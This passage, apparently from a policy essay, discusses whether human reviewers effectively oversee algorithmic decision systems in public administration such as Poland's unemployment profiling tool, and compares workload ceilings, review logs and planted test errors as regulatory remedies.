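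The Polish case supports much of this argument. Counsellors could change the result, which made the system look merely advisory, while auditors and judges found its defects. But Green's evidence does not show that reviewers always fail. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Similarly, radiologists in the German mammography study found cancers by checking the AI's alerts.

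*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how well staff oversee a system. This matters for Green's conclusion because a government can change staffing and reporting rules more easily than human psychology.

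Institutional approval can fail too, as it did with Robodebt. Green could answer that officials there concealed the legal problems, and that his public justifications are meant to prevent such concealment. The EDPS takes a middle position, keeping human reviewers as one safeguard among several but also recommending public evaluation and approval before an organisation deploys a system. It says unlawful systems should be banned rather than left to reviewers to correct.

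Green would allow human review where an agency can show that it works, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Such evidence would apply only to the caseload at which the agency tested its reviewers. An approval could state that caseload and lapse if the agency cut posts or raised quotas. Neither Green's proposal nor the EDPS paper includes this condition. Without it, an agency could win approval with a caseload of 20 cases a day and then raise it to 60.

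### Ceilings, logs and planted errors

A regulator that wanted to protect reviewers' time could limit their workload, inspect records of their reviews or test whether they catch errors.

| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ceiling | Protects time before a wrong decision takes effect | Can become a target, and treats easy and hard cases alike unless the rule weights them |
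| Logs of review time and overrides | Cheap, and exposes extreme cases | A slow review may still be careless, and staff can change inputs without an override |
| Planted test cases | Measures whether reviewers catch errors | Covers only the kinds of error that the testers think of |

A ceiling is the only one of the three that directly gives reviewers more time, and the limit on cervical smears shows that a regulator can write and enforce one. It is also the most expensive. If Polish counsellors had been guaranteed 20 minutes for each interview, they could have seen 20 people in 400 usable minutes instead of about 65, and the job centres would have needed roughly three times as many staff to see the same number of people. A ceiling also doesn't address adherence targets or missing files.

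Logs of review times are easy to keep because most software already records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. They are most useful at the extremes, since nobody can review a medical file in a second or two. Other times are ambiguous, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. A log has little effect unless somebody has decided in advance which figure is unacceptable. Poland's ministry had published its interview times by 2016, but the system continued until 2019. Managers can also use logs to reward speed.

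Planted errors give the most direct evidence and take little staff time. In the invented office with 15 reviewers and 600 cases a day, suppose managers plant 400 wrong recommendations over a year and reviewers catch 80% of them. If each one caught takes 30 minutes and each one missed takes 6, the test takes 168 hours, less than 1% of the office's working time. With 400 cases, the measured catch rate would normally be within about 4 percentage points of the true one. A single reviewer would see only about 27 of them, which widens the margin to about 15 points, so managers could use the results to judge the office but not to rank its staff.

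The office would have to make each planted case realistic enough that reviewers did not recognise it, and withdraw it before it affected anyone. The office would also need to know the right answer to each case, which is easier for an income calculation than for an asylum claim. Such a test would not have revealed the fixed proportions in the Polish formula.

Planted errors, caseload ceilings and logs work better together. A regulator could test reviewers with planted errors at several caseloads, set the ceiling below the point at which they start to miss more, and use the logs to check that the office keeps to it. An office that ran its own tests would have a reason to plant obvious errors. The EDPS recommends external audits of human oversight, and an outside auditor could choose the errors and the test days.
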